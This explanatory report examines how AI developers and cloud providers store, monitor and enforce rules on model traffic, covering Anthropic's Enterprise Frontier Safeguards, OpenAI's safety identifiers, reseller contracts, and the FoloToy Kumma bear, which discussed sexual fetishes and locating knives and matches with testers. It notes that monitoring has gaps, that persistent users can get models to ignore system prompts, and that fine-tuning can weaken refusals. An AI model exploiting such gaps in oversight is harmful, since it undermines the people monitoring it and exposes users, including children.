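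The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, allows a company to have a supplier store personal data if there is a legal basis and a suitable contract. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that storing the data violates the GDPR, which seems too strong. InfoQ's more plausible account is that customers would need to amend agreements, update their lists of suppliers and reconsider the legal basis for each use.

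Customers' security teams had no time to prepare, because AWS switched on the data-sharing option in the same minute as it launched the models, without warning them. A company could block the option for all its staff, but AWS explained how in an unannounced subsection of its documentation. Bedrock also recorded changes to the setting in a separate log, so a security team watching the usual one would miss them.

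The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports this and adds that any stored copy can leak or end up in court. In 2025 a court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because it had never held their data.

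These are good reasons for Anthropic not to hold the text, but weaker reasons against any retention, since a bank already stores many confidential documents. According to DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that customers used to having nothing stored would dislike the rule, and that the company could lose business if competitors didn't follow.

### OpenAI's scheme

OpenAI publicly took the opposite position to Anthropic's on 19 August, promising to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. OpenAI began introducing the system in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's technical guide by the consultancy Convective.

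OpenAI's software saves an exchange only when a safety classifier refers it for further checking or a sampling rule selects it. The software encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry pointing to the record. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the text.

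Automated systems then look for misuse across related exchanges. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. If the customer wants to appeal, it may send OpenAI the text.

OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for particular customers. In the milder version, it stores their text in encrypted logs on its own machines, and no person reads it unless the law requires. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep flagged text and have people read it. Either way, it must notify the customer in writing beforehand. This is fair to innocent customers, but it also gives those misusing the model a chance to stop before OpenAI starts storing their text.

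### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work

The day after OpenAI's preview, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let companies hold the 30 days of data themselves (cited in Popular AI, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*). Anthropic announced the plan on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Work on it probably began well before OpenAI's post, because eight members of a security group for large US financial institutions had spent months on the design with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers in all, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. A public beta opened in November.

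Suppose a bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic and has turned on every part of EFS. When an employee sends a prompt, classifiers screen it immediately, as they do under ordinary ZDR, and Fable answers. The prompt and answer then go into the bank's own cloud account, where the bank controls access and encrypts the text with its own keys. Anthropic keeps no copy once the transfer is complete.

Anthropic's automated systems scan the stored conversations over a rolling window for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. If the systems find a worrying pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team collects the case and can feed it into the software it uses for its other alarms.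 To find out what happened, the team opens the bank's own logs, which nobody at Anthropic can read.

On Bedrock and in the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the detection and the data stays in its cloud. EFS was not yet available on Microsoft Foundry in late November, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storing and moving the data. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so customers can choose only some of them.

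| | June rule, buying from Anthropic | EFS, all options on | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, for referred and sampled exchanges |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic; eligible customers may add their own | The customer | The customer, if it manages its own keys |
| Who runs the detection | Anthropic | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude | OpenAI |
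| Who receives the flag | Anthropic | The customer | The customer; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Can the developer's staff read flagged text? | Yes | No | No, unless the customer shares it |

Both companies describe these schemes as compatible with zero data retention, but that is true only for the provider. The bank now has to keep 30 days of conversations. Popular AI complained in August that moving a mandatory copy doesn't abolish it. EFS also wouldn't help a company whose own policy forbids keeping such records.

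Even if the text is encrypted with the customer's keys, the developer's software must decrypt it to scan it. DeepLearning.AI pointed out in early September that neither company had explained how its software did this or what criteria it used to decide that something was unsafe. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, describes some possible methods in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. One is confidential computing, in which the processor isolates a program's memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Another is remote attestation, which lets a customer check that a distant machine is running the software it is supposed to run. Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates seem hardest to me in only one respect, because a customer who has checked one version of a scanner has to check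 the next one too.

### When AWS stopped sharing with Anthropic

Sometime before 4 November, AWS dropped the sharing requirement and took over the human review. AWS explains the new setting at length in its documentation but doesn't say when or why it made the change.

Customer pressure is the obvious explanation, and EFS on Bedrock follows the same principle, with AWS running the checks inside its own cloud. But Anthropic had said from the start that Bedrock data would stay with AWS, so perhaps AWS had no review process ready in June and used data sharing as a stopgap. That would also fit Google's August set-up instructions, which included a sharing step missing from Anthropic's description of Google's platform. Both explanations may be partly right.

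Anthropic had argued that defenders must correlate activity across time and accounts. Whatever the reason, it gave up a good deal by relying on AWS to do this for Bedrock while doing it itself for direct customers. Someone with accounts on Bedrock, on Google-managed Claude and directly with Anthropic may be monitored by three companies that each see a third of the requests, as in the second row of the calculation. The companies could recover much of the loss by sharing flags and account details, without sharing prompts, but the published descriptions of EFS don't commit them to doing so.

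### When the customer reviews itself

EFS works best when the customer is the victim. A bank whose credentials have been stolen, or whose AI agent has accessed the wrong database, wants to know and has the staff to respond. The bank also knows things Anthropic doesn't, such as whether an employee who seems to be attacking a server was hired to test it.

The arrangement is much weaker if the customer is at fault. If a company's managers use Fable to break into a competitor's network, the Safety Case goes to a security team that works for those managers, and Anthropic's staff cannot open the logs to see what the team ignored. The immediate classifiers may still block some of the requests. But Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what happens if a customer fails to act on a flag, or whether Anthropic receives any version of the flag. OpenAI's scheme is better here because the category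 and severity reach someone outside the customer's control.

A conflict of interest can also arise without any conspiracy. If the software firm with the contract-checking app used EFS, it would receive the flags about its own subscribers, who pay it. Anthropic says it is working to support products of this kind.

For a large bank the risk is probably small, since it has regulators, auditors and a programme for catching dishonest employees. The risk would grow if Anthropic extended EFS to companies with less supervision. EFS has a drawback even with honest customers, because Anthropic doesn't use the stored conversations to train its classifiers. If a new technique gets past the classifiers at one bank, Anthropic may not hear of it unless the bank reports it.

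### The exemption until EFS is ready

In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR until they could move to EFS, and it later added Fable 5.2. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts customers it considers eligible, and others can apply. The exemption covers a company's internal business applications, so the software firm could use it for its staff's work but not for the app it sells, unless Anthropic agreed separate terms for that product.

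The exemption removes only the storage of conversations and the review of stored ones. Anthropic's usage policy still applies, its classifiers screen every request in real time, and its enforcement systems cover all traffic. Anthropic can also change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

This leaves the exempt customers with roughly the protection that Anthropic had called insufficient, in which a system checks each request and then discards it. Anthropic evidently considers this risk acceptable for a few months with organisations it has selected, though their importance as customers may also have influenced the decision.

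## Whose rules apply, and who can cut a user off?

Companies exempt from Anthropic's storage rule still have to follow its usage policy, and so does everyone who uses their products. Anthropic counts anyone who sends text to its models as a user, including "customers accessing Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers". The freight company's employee who checked a supplier's contract is therefore one of Anthropic's users, even though the employee has an account only with a small software firm's app and has probably never seen the policy.

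Anthropic relies on a chain of contracts to bind that employee, because calling them a user isn't enough. Each company in the chain is responsible for the next one down. How well this works depends on which duties the contracts impose and whether someone further up can cut off the right person when a company fails to meet them.

### How the policy travels down the chain

The software firm accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which incorporate the usage policy and apply it to "Customer and its Users". The firm then has its own terms with the freight company, which has its own rules for staff. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require employers that provide Claude through a workplace plan to tell their staff that Anthropic's policy applies. App makers have to warn users that Claude's answers may be wrong, but Anthropic's general terms don't require them to tell users about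 the policy. If the software firm never mentions the policy, the freight company's employee hasn't promised to follow it, but the firm is still responsible for what the employee does.

xAI, the developer of Grok, says its licence for app makers creates no "direct contractual relationship" between xAI and the apps' users. If a user breaks the rules, xAI's contractual claim is against the app maker.

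Resellers also pass the terms down to their customers. Carahsoft, which resells software to American public bodies, has a contract file that includes OpenAI clauses on end users, and these closely match OpenAI's own agreement. A 2025 copy of Anthropic's terms for Carahsoft's customers attaches to each order the version of certain documents in force when the order starts. These documents clearly include the service-specific terms, but the wording is ambiguous and may also cover the usage policy.

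This matters when the policy changes. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. On the broader reading, a reseller's customer whose order began in October would still be under the old policy after direct customers had moved to the new one.

### What the customer has to do

Under OpenAI's Services Agreement, a customer "will not permit End Users to" break OpenAI's policies, but OpenAI mostly lets the customer decide how to prevent this. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require making users log in, and perhaps asking for a credit card or identity card.

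The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services requires apps to detect fraudulent behaviour both at sign-up and during use, and to have strong technical controls on the model's inputs and outputs. Customers must also give users a way to report abuse. On paper, Microsoft's requirements are the most demanding of those described here, although the company would have difficulty checking from outside whether an app's controls are effective.

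Anthropic now judges customers by their users' conduct rather than by their efforts to control it. In its terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) asked customers to use "reasonable efforts" to keep their end users within the policy. The current commercial terms contain no such standard. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that "any User" is breaking the rules, so even a firm with excellent safeguards can lose access because of one determined user.

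AWS asks customers who receive an abuse report from its trust and safety team to acknowledge it within 24 hours, look for the cause, fix it and report back, according to its *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*. The report includes identification numbers for a small sample of the prompts. But Bedrock's customer logging is off by default, so a software firm that never turned it on and keeps no records of its own couldn't use those numbers to find the prompts.

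Anthropic's customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use Claude. AWS emails its questions to the address on the account and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply. A firm could lose access to Bedrock because that address belonged to an employee who had left.

Finally, the customer accepts liability. If someone sues Anthropic over a use of Claude that broke the usage policy, the customer responsible for that use must defend the case and pay any judgment. Anthropic's terms cap most other liabilities at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but the cap doesn't cover this one. A firm that spends $20,000 a year on Claude could owe far more than that. An older version of OpenAI's business terms has a similar clause, which covers any third party's claim related to the customer's app. These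 clauses give app makers a reason to watch their users, but they don't prevent misuse, and a small company may not have the money to pay.

### When two companies' rules differ

A business that uses Claude on Bedrock has to follow AWS's policies as well as Anthropic's, because Anthropic requires cloud customers to follow the cloud company's policies. When the two companies' rules differ, the business usually has to follow the stricter one, since either company can object and neither can waive the other's rules.

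The lists differ. Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical and safety purposes. Microsoft's 2025 code forbids customers to infer emotions from faces, speech or movement, with no such exception. Anthropic's rule would therefore allow a company to detect distress in lorry drivers from their faces, but Microsoft's would not.

It is less clear what would happen if that company used Claude on Microsoft Foundry. According to a help forum answer from Microsoft, Anthropic's terms govern the prompts and answers there. But Microsoft's code of conduct covers "Microsoft AI Services", a term defined in another document, and the company would need to ask a lawyer whether that includes Claude.

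In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers and warned that the variety could fragment the rules along the supply chain. An operator that switches among several developers' models has to comply with all of their policies, or limit its app to what the strictest one allows.

In practice, the company that can see the traffic usually decides what the rules mean. Anthropic's policy allows people to attack a computer system if its owner has authorised the test. AWS would have to judge whether a suspicious request on Bedrock fell within that exception, while Anthropic would judge requests on Foundry, so two customers doing identical work could get different answers under the same policy.

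Anthropic's service-specific terms allow it to retain and review text from Covered Models, including text that arrives through a cloud platform, although AWS now states that it shares none of this text from Bedrock with Anthropic. If that arrangement changed again, customers would already have agreed to let Anthropic retain and review their text.

An operator that disagrees with a decision has little recourse. Anthropic's terms require both sides to try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before either can go to arbitration, and Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. An app that depends on Claude could be offline for six weeks before an arbitrator looked at the case. Whoever can switch off the service therefore has most of the power, even if the operator understands the disputed use better.

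### From one request to the whole model

Companies can cut off access at several levels. They can make a broader cut knowing less about who was responsible, but more innocent people then lose the service.

| What is cut off | Who can do it | What they must know | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | The company running the classifiers, or the operator | What the request contains | Nobody, though the sender may be innocent |
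| One end user | The operator; the developer if it receives end-user identifiers | Which requests come from the same person | Anyone sharing that person's account |
| One key | The customer or its supplier | Which key the requests used | Everyone who relies on the key, until the customer replaces it |
| One customer | The developer or cloud company | Which account the requests came from | All of the customer's end users |
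| One platform | The developer or cloud company | Nothing about individual users | Every customer using the developer's models there |
| The model | The developer | Nothing about individual users | Everyone using the model |

Blocking a single request does the least damage. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay an answer while it runs further checks, and withhold the answer if it fails them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that, for customers with zero data retention, the company also blocks individual requests that look like suspicious cybersecurity work, which can interrupt an answer partway through. OpenAI admits that these systems sometimes flag legitimate research. A wrongly flagged user loses only one answer, but a user who is breaking the rules can reword the request and try again.

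An operator can remove one end user by closing that person's account. OpenAI can block one end user only if the operator attaches a separate identifier for each person. It blocks the identifier when it is highly confident that the person has broken its rules, and it has no way to reverse the block. OpenAI currently describes this block as applying to risky biology and chemistry. For cybersecurity, the suspension is temporary and comes after warnings and human review, and the customer can appeal. The permanent block seems harsh for someone flagged by mistake, since biologists also make unusual requests.

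Revoking a key works well against theft. If someone steals the software firm's key, the firm can cancel it, issue a new one and restore its app without restoring the thief's access. Revocation works badly against one of the app's own users, who regains access along with everyone else once the app has a new key. The firm could limit the damage by giving each corporate customer a separate key, so that revoking the freight company's key wouldn't cut off the other subscribers.

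When a supplier can't identify the end user, its main sanction is to suspend the customer. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the whole organisation's access to the model. AWS can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock, so a customer who broke Anthropic's rules could also lose access to other companies' models, such as Qwen and Kimi.

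Microsoft normally gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem first, except when the abuse is severe or recurring, according to a 2025 copy of Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*. The service may still be blocked in the meantime. In a forum exchange published by Microsoft (2026), a customer using $1,000 of free start-up credits complained about being blocked. A moderator replied that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the customer's entire Azure OpenAI resource, which is one installation of the service within an Azure account. The customer didn't want to pay for a support plan to get it back. Appeals may be hardest for small customers, though one complaint can't show how common this is.

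Anthropic must give a customer 30 days to correct a serious breach before ending the contract over it, but it can suspend access without waiting and promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice. *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*, a blog post, cites reports of whole companies losing access to Claude. The contract allows this, but the post is weak evidence of how often it happens.

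A developer's suppliers can also cause users to lose access. Anthropic's terms let it suspend a customer if one of Anthropic's suppliers stops providing something the service needs. If a cloud company cut Anthropic off, Anthropic's customers could lose Claude without being accused of anything. Anthropic also disclaims responsibility for changes that cloud platforms make.

A developer cuts off the most users by withdrawing a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the American export control directive. Developers also routinely retire old models. Anthropic says Microsoft Foundry follows Anthropic's schedule for retiring Claude models, so a developer that doesn't run the cloud's billing or logins can still decide when every customer there has to switch models.

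### Finding one user behind a shared key

Before chatbots became popular, researchers were considering how a host could monitor its customers. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), by Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, discussed patterns of use that might justify a closer look at a customer of services such as facial recognition. It focused mainly on misuse by the customer. When the customer runs an app for thousands of people, the host has to work out which of them is responsible.

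In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh called the point beyond which a company can't see along its supply chain the "accountability horizon". An end-user identifier lets a supplier see slightly further.

OpenAI calls its version a safety identifier. The operator puts a user's email address or username through a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same code but is hard to reverse. The operator then attaches that code to each of the user's requests. For people who aren't logged in, the operator can send a code for the current session. OpenAI recommends safety identifiers for apps with individual users but doesn't require them. The identifier replaced an earlier field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*.

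The contract-checking app shows why identifiers matter. Suppose each of its five thousand users sends sixty requests, one of them is misusing the model, and the invented flag rates from the earlier calculation apply. The misuser produces about three flags, and the other users together produce about 3,000. A supplier that sees only the account's total cannot notice the extra three.

If the app sends identifiers, the supplier can list everyone with at least three flags. The misuser is more likely than not to be on the list, alongside about 110 innocent users. Someone would still have to examine those cases, but nearly 4,900 other people would no longer be under suspicion.

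Sometimes the misuse is obvious from one request, such as a demand for working malware. Without identifiers, the supplier can't tell which of the app's users sent it. It can suspend everyone, or it can leave the account open and try to block the misuser's next request. OpenAI warns customers that it may temporarily cut off an entire organisation if suspicious cybersecurity activity passes its thresholds and the customer hasn't supplied identifiers.

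The supplier can avoid this choice if the software firm helps. The firm can match the time of the request against its own login records and close one account. This takes at least a few hours and works only if the firm kept records and wants to find the culprit. It has a strong reason to cooperate, because it would lose all its subscribers at once if the supplier suspended everyone.

Azure's identifier has helped the operator find a misuser, while OpenAI's also lets the supplier block one. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) describes a March 2024 feature that used Azure's "user" field to score each end user for potentially abusive behaviour. The operator received the report and decided what to do. Microsoft's separate abuse monitoring system worked at the level of the whole resource. In a 2025 copy of its instructions, Microsoft tells customers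 to supply their own database if they want the detailed results for each user.

An Anthropic beta feature can cover companies further down the chain. A platform registers each of its customers and attaches the resulting code to their requests. According to *Create User Profile*, the platform labels each profile as an individual end user of its product or a company it resells Claude to. The record can include a country, an account status and a hashed email address. The platform supplies these details, and Anthropic doesn't verify them, according to *User Profiles*.

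Identifiers can pass through several companies if each one forwards them. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, updated in September 2026, describes a gateway that sends the same identifier to whichever service answers the request, even if the gateway switches models partway through. The identifier reaches OpenAI's models on Azure and Bedrock, and Anthropic's on Bedrock and Google's cloud. AWS's page on abuse detection mentions suspending customers but not individual identifiers, so an app maker can't assume that sending identifiers to Bedrock will protect its other users from a suspension.

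All these schemes rely on the operator's honesty and competence. A blocked user can return with a new email address unless the operator prevents it, as OpenAI asks operators to do. A session code may last for only one visit. A dishonest operator could attach a new code to every request, making sixty requests from one person look like single requests from sixty people. The supplier would still see the account's total number of requests, and might find it suspicious that no user ever returned, but it would again have to decide whether to suspend everyone on the account.

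### How often companies use these powers

Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies. Anthropic's commercial terms, OpenAI's description of its safety checks and AWS's guide to abuse reports describe sanctions, but they still don't include figures for how many customers or end users have lost access, either in total or among people who reach a model through a cloud platform.

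A developer's total of banned accounts wouldn't fill this gap, because it would include only the accounts the developer knows about. If AWS suspended the software firm on Bedrock for breaking Anthropic's policy, AWS would have a record of the suspension, but Anthropic might never learn of it. If the software firm closed one employee's account, AWS might not know either. An outsider comparing enforcement across routes would also need figures from the cloud companies and large operators, including how many suspensions they reversed on appeal.

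## What can an app change about a model's safeguards?

The software firm with the contract-checking app can close an employee's account, and it also writes the system prompt, decides who may sign up and chooses what the model can remember and do. The model's developer cannot easily check most of these choices from outside. Some protections in the developer's own chatbot are missing from the firm's app unless the firm adds them.

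### What the operator controls

The system prompt is the easiest thing to change. The software firm might use it to tell Claude to discuss only contracts, which narrows the app's scope without altering the model. But a persistent user may get the model to ignore that instruction. The firm can also add separate filters that check the user's text before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user. These filters can still work when the model has ignored its instructions.

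How much of a conversation an app remembers also affects safety. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested talking toys for the American consumer group PIRG in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. The Miko 3 robot seemed to forget each question after answering it, except in a chat mode that remembered a few exchanges. This made it less engaging, but it also gave a child little chance to lead it gradually towards an unsuitable subject. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. An operator can reduce that risk by keeping conversations short.

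Age checks are also up to the operator. PIRG's testers could set the user's age to five on Miko 3 and on Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio unrelated to xAI's model. Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, had no age setting.

Tools let a model act, for example by searching the web, sending emails or moving machinery. Anthropic holds operators responsible for whatever their AI agents do through tools. If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, the equipment or a separate controller must enforce the limits on speed and force, and a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment. Anthropic would struggle to confirm from the prompts that any of these safeguards are in place.

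Fine-tuning is a deeper change because it alters the model's weights. The operator supplies examples, and the company offering the service trains a custom version of the model on them. Some examples weaken the model's trained refusals, but the company can check all of them before training.

Some safeguards require a qualified person. OpenAI forbids apps that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review legal advice to an individual before it is delivered, but exempts business work that doesn't concern a specific individual. The contract-checking app probably falls within that exemption while it serves freight companies. If the firm started selling it to tenants in dispute with their landlords, it would need someone qualified to review the advice, and Anthropic couldn't tell from the traffic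 whether that review had happened.

The operator also decides how much to tell the developer about its users, including whether to attach end-user identifiers.

### Protections that stay in the developer's app

| Protection | In the developer's own app | In an app built through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Part of the model | Part of the model, unless fine-tuning weakens them |
| System prompt | The developer writes it | The operator writes it |
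| Minimum age | The developer sets and applies it | The operator has to apply it |
| Filters suited to the audience | The developer chooses them | The operator chooses them |
| Memory and length of conversation | The developer sets the limits | The operator sets them, within the model's capacity |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer does it | The developer or cloud company does it, and the operator may add its own |

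Developers have said that their chatbots get some protections first. In early 2024, testers put voting questions to five models through their APIs. Fortune (2024) reported that four gave the false answer that Nevada voters couldn't register in the last weeks before election day. Meta and Google replied that their consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on accurate voting information. Anthropic said it was adding its election safeguards to the Claude chatbot first and hoped to improve the API's controls later, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. A Meta spokesman referred operators to a guide on responsible use but wasn't sure whether it mentioned elections.

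In 2026, Claude's safeguards still came partly from training and partly from measures added in deployment. In April, Anthropic reported that in simulated attempts to use its models for political influence operations, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Anthropic said that extra monitoring and its own system prompt reduce the risk further once the models are in use. An operator who writes a different system prompt still gets the trained model but loses the protection that Anthropic's prompt adds.

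Operators often have good reasons to want different instructions. An election office might want its assistant to answer only from official documents, and a novelist's writing tool needs to write villains. But an operator may not realise which safeguards are missing. In March 2026, OpenAI published safety policies for teenagers, written as prompts that operators can use in their own apps. They cover risks including sexual and violent content, dangerous challenges and romantic role-play. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) notes that they don't reflect all of OpenAI's internal safeguards, so an operator who adopts every one may still protect teenagers less well than ChatGPT does.

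### How OpenAI stopped reviewing apps

OpenAI used to review apps before they launched. According to its changelog, in February 2021 it clarified a ban on apps that generate tweets or Instagram posts, and in March it added detailed requirements for uses it judged case by case. That November it revised a list of uses it would almost always approve. In March 2022 it reorganised the rules under the name "App Review", and in June it sorted apps into categories, each with its own requirements.

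OpenAI dropped most of this process within about two weeks. From 25 October 2022, operators still had to submit their apps but could launch without waiting for approval if they followed the rules. On 9 November, OpenAI dropped registration as well. It therefore had no queue of apps to review when demand for its models rose sharply after it released ChatGPT three weeks later.

OpenAI gave few reasons. The October entry describes an "outcomes-based approach", which presumably meant judging apps by what they did rather than what their makers planned. OpenAI credited better safety features and content filters when it ended the GPT-3 waiting list in late 2021, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI removes API waitlist, expanding access to GPT-3 models*, an automated summary of the announcement. The cost of reviewing thousands of apps by hand was probably another reason.

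Automated and manual monitoring replaced the review, backed by moderation tools for operators and the threat of losing access. Monitoring may detect changes made to an app after approval, which the review would have missed. But Shevlane proposed comparing an app's prompts with what its maker had promised, which is impossible if the maker never had to promise anything. A review can also reveal facts that the prompts may not, such as whether the app will run inside a toy.

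OpenAI's October 2026 policy revision again required approval for intermediaries, but not for ordinary apps. It also set approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes these requirements as incorporating existing principles. The revised policy forbids exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content, but a company does not need approval under the new rule to put an OpenAI model in a teddy bear.

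OpenAI keeps more control over apps that other companies offer inside ChatGPT. It may review, test or remove these apps at any time, although it doesn't promise to monitor them.

### FoloToy's talking bear

PIRG's test of Kumma, an AI toy, shows what can happen without a review. In 2025, Murray and colleagues bought four toys and fully tested three, because the fourth couldn't stay connected to the internet. They checked for unsuitable content, features that discourage a child from leaving, privacy problems and parental controls. Kumma cost $99 and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model on a website.

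In short conversations, all three toys tended to avoid talking about sex, drugs and violence or refer the child to an adult, but Kumma often gave some information first. It told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sexual fetishes in detail and introduced topics the testers hadn't raised, including role-play between teachers and students. Curio's rocket kept to its limits even in long conversations.

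These results show that Kumma's safeguards could fail badly, but not how often they failed, because toys can vary their answers to the same question. The testers were also adults, and they note that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions.

PIRG asked OpenAI about companies using its models in children's products. OpenAI replied that its policies require these companies to keep minors safe, that it gives the companies tools to detect harmful content, and that it monitors activity for violations. It also said that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. PIRG couldn't tell whether toymakers had to use the detection tools.

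PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The technology news site Futurism reported that FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then told PIRG that it had suspended all product sales and started a safety audit.

OpenAI had not announced any action against FoloToy before PIRG's report. Problems like this are hard for OpenAI to detect, partly because much of what Kumma, FoloToy's toy bear, said might be acceptable in a conversation between an adult and ChatGPT. It was unacceptable because children were likely to be listening, which FoloToy knew better than OpenAI did. OpenAI's monitoring could have taken this into account if the system prompt described a children's toy. Otherwise, OpenAI might have had to learn about the toy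 from another source.

The suspension also couldn't cover everything PIRG had found. Kumma gave the detailed instructions for lighting a match after the testers had switched it to a model from the French developer Mistral, and OpenAI had no control over that version. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) nonetheless linked the suspension to Kumma's advice on how to find and light matches.

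The news agency AFP soon found Kumma for sale again on FoloToy's website, now using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. When PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed fetishes. PIRG said FoloToy had made changes after its audit (Combs, 2025).

FoloToy had changed both the supplier and the toy, so the retest can't show which change helped. OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of the suspension. FoloToy responded quickly by stopping sales of its whole range, but an operator that can replace its supplier within weeks doesn't have to satisfy the old one. The public evidence that the bear had improved came from PIRG's second test, which no developer had to commission.

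### The election test

A year later, Anthropic and a group of researchers disagreed about whether a test through the API was a fair test of Claude. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on errors in chatbots' answers before the American midterm elections. Much of the evidence came from a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and three Google services, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG).

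IFPG's researchers asked AI platforms common questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October, they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

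Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because IFPG had done part of its research through an API. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's story.

Both could be right, because Anthropic said only that some safeguards "may" have been missing. Extra instructions could make a real difference, for instance by telling Claude to send people to their election office for deadlines. They might do little if Claude relied on an outdated page. A lack of web access probably doesn't explain the errors, since all the services in the study commonly cited websites.

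How much IFPG's comparison proves depends on how many answers it included. Suppose Claude was wrong a third of the time through the API and a quarter of the time on the web. If each answer is independent, researchers would need about 460 answers from each route for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With far fewer answers, the two routes could easily look comparable even if the web version was preventing a quarter of the errors.

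Even if Anthropic is right about its own website, the API results matter to people who use Claude through other companies' apps. An app that answers voters' questions through the API may lack the website's safeguards, and its users have no reason to know about the difference.

NPR also ran its own test of five chatbots, posing as three New York voters with different politics. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After follow-ups, such as saying the voter was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. None gave the independent voter a list. Aciman said Claude had framed its lists as responses to the voter's criteria, and that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in one week in September.

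Anthropic said it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its answers to such requests. That change doesn't apply to an operator's app with its own system prompt, so the operator has to notice the problem and make a similar change.

### Comparing one model in different apps

To measure an app's effect, a researcher would ask the same version of a model the same questions on the same day and change only the system prompt, filters or tools. Tests from 2025 and 2026 rarely do this. IFPG's check of Claude comes closest, but the published account gives only its conclusion. The gap between Copilot and ChatGPT may not come from the apps. Microsoft has long relied on OpenAI's models for Copilot, but the results don't show that the same model answered in both.

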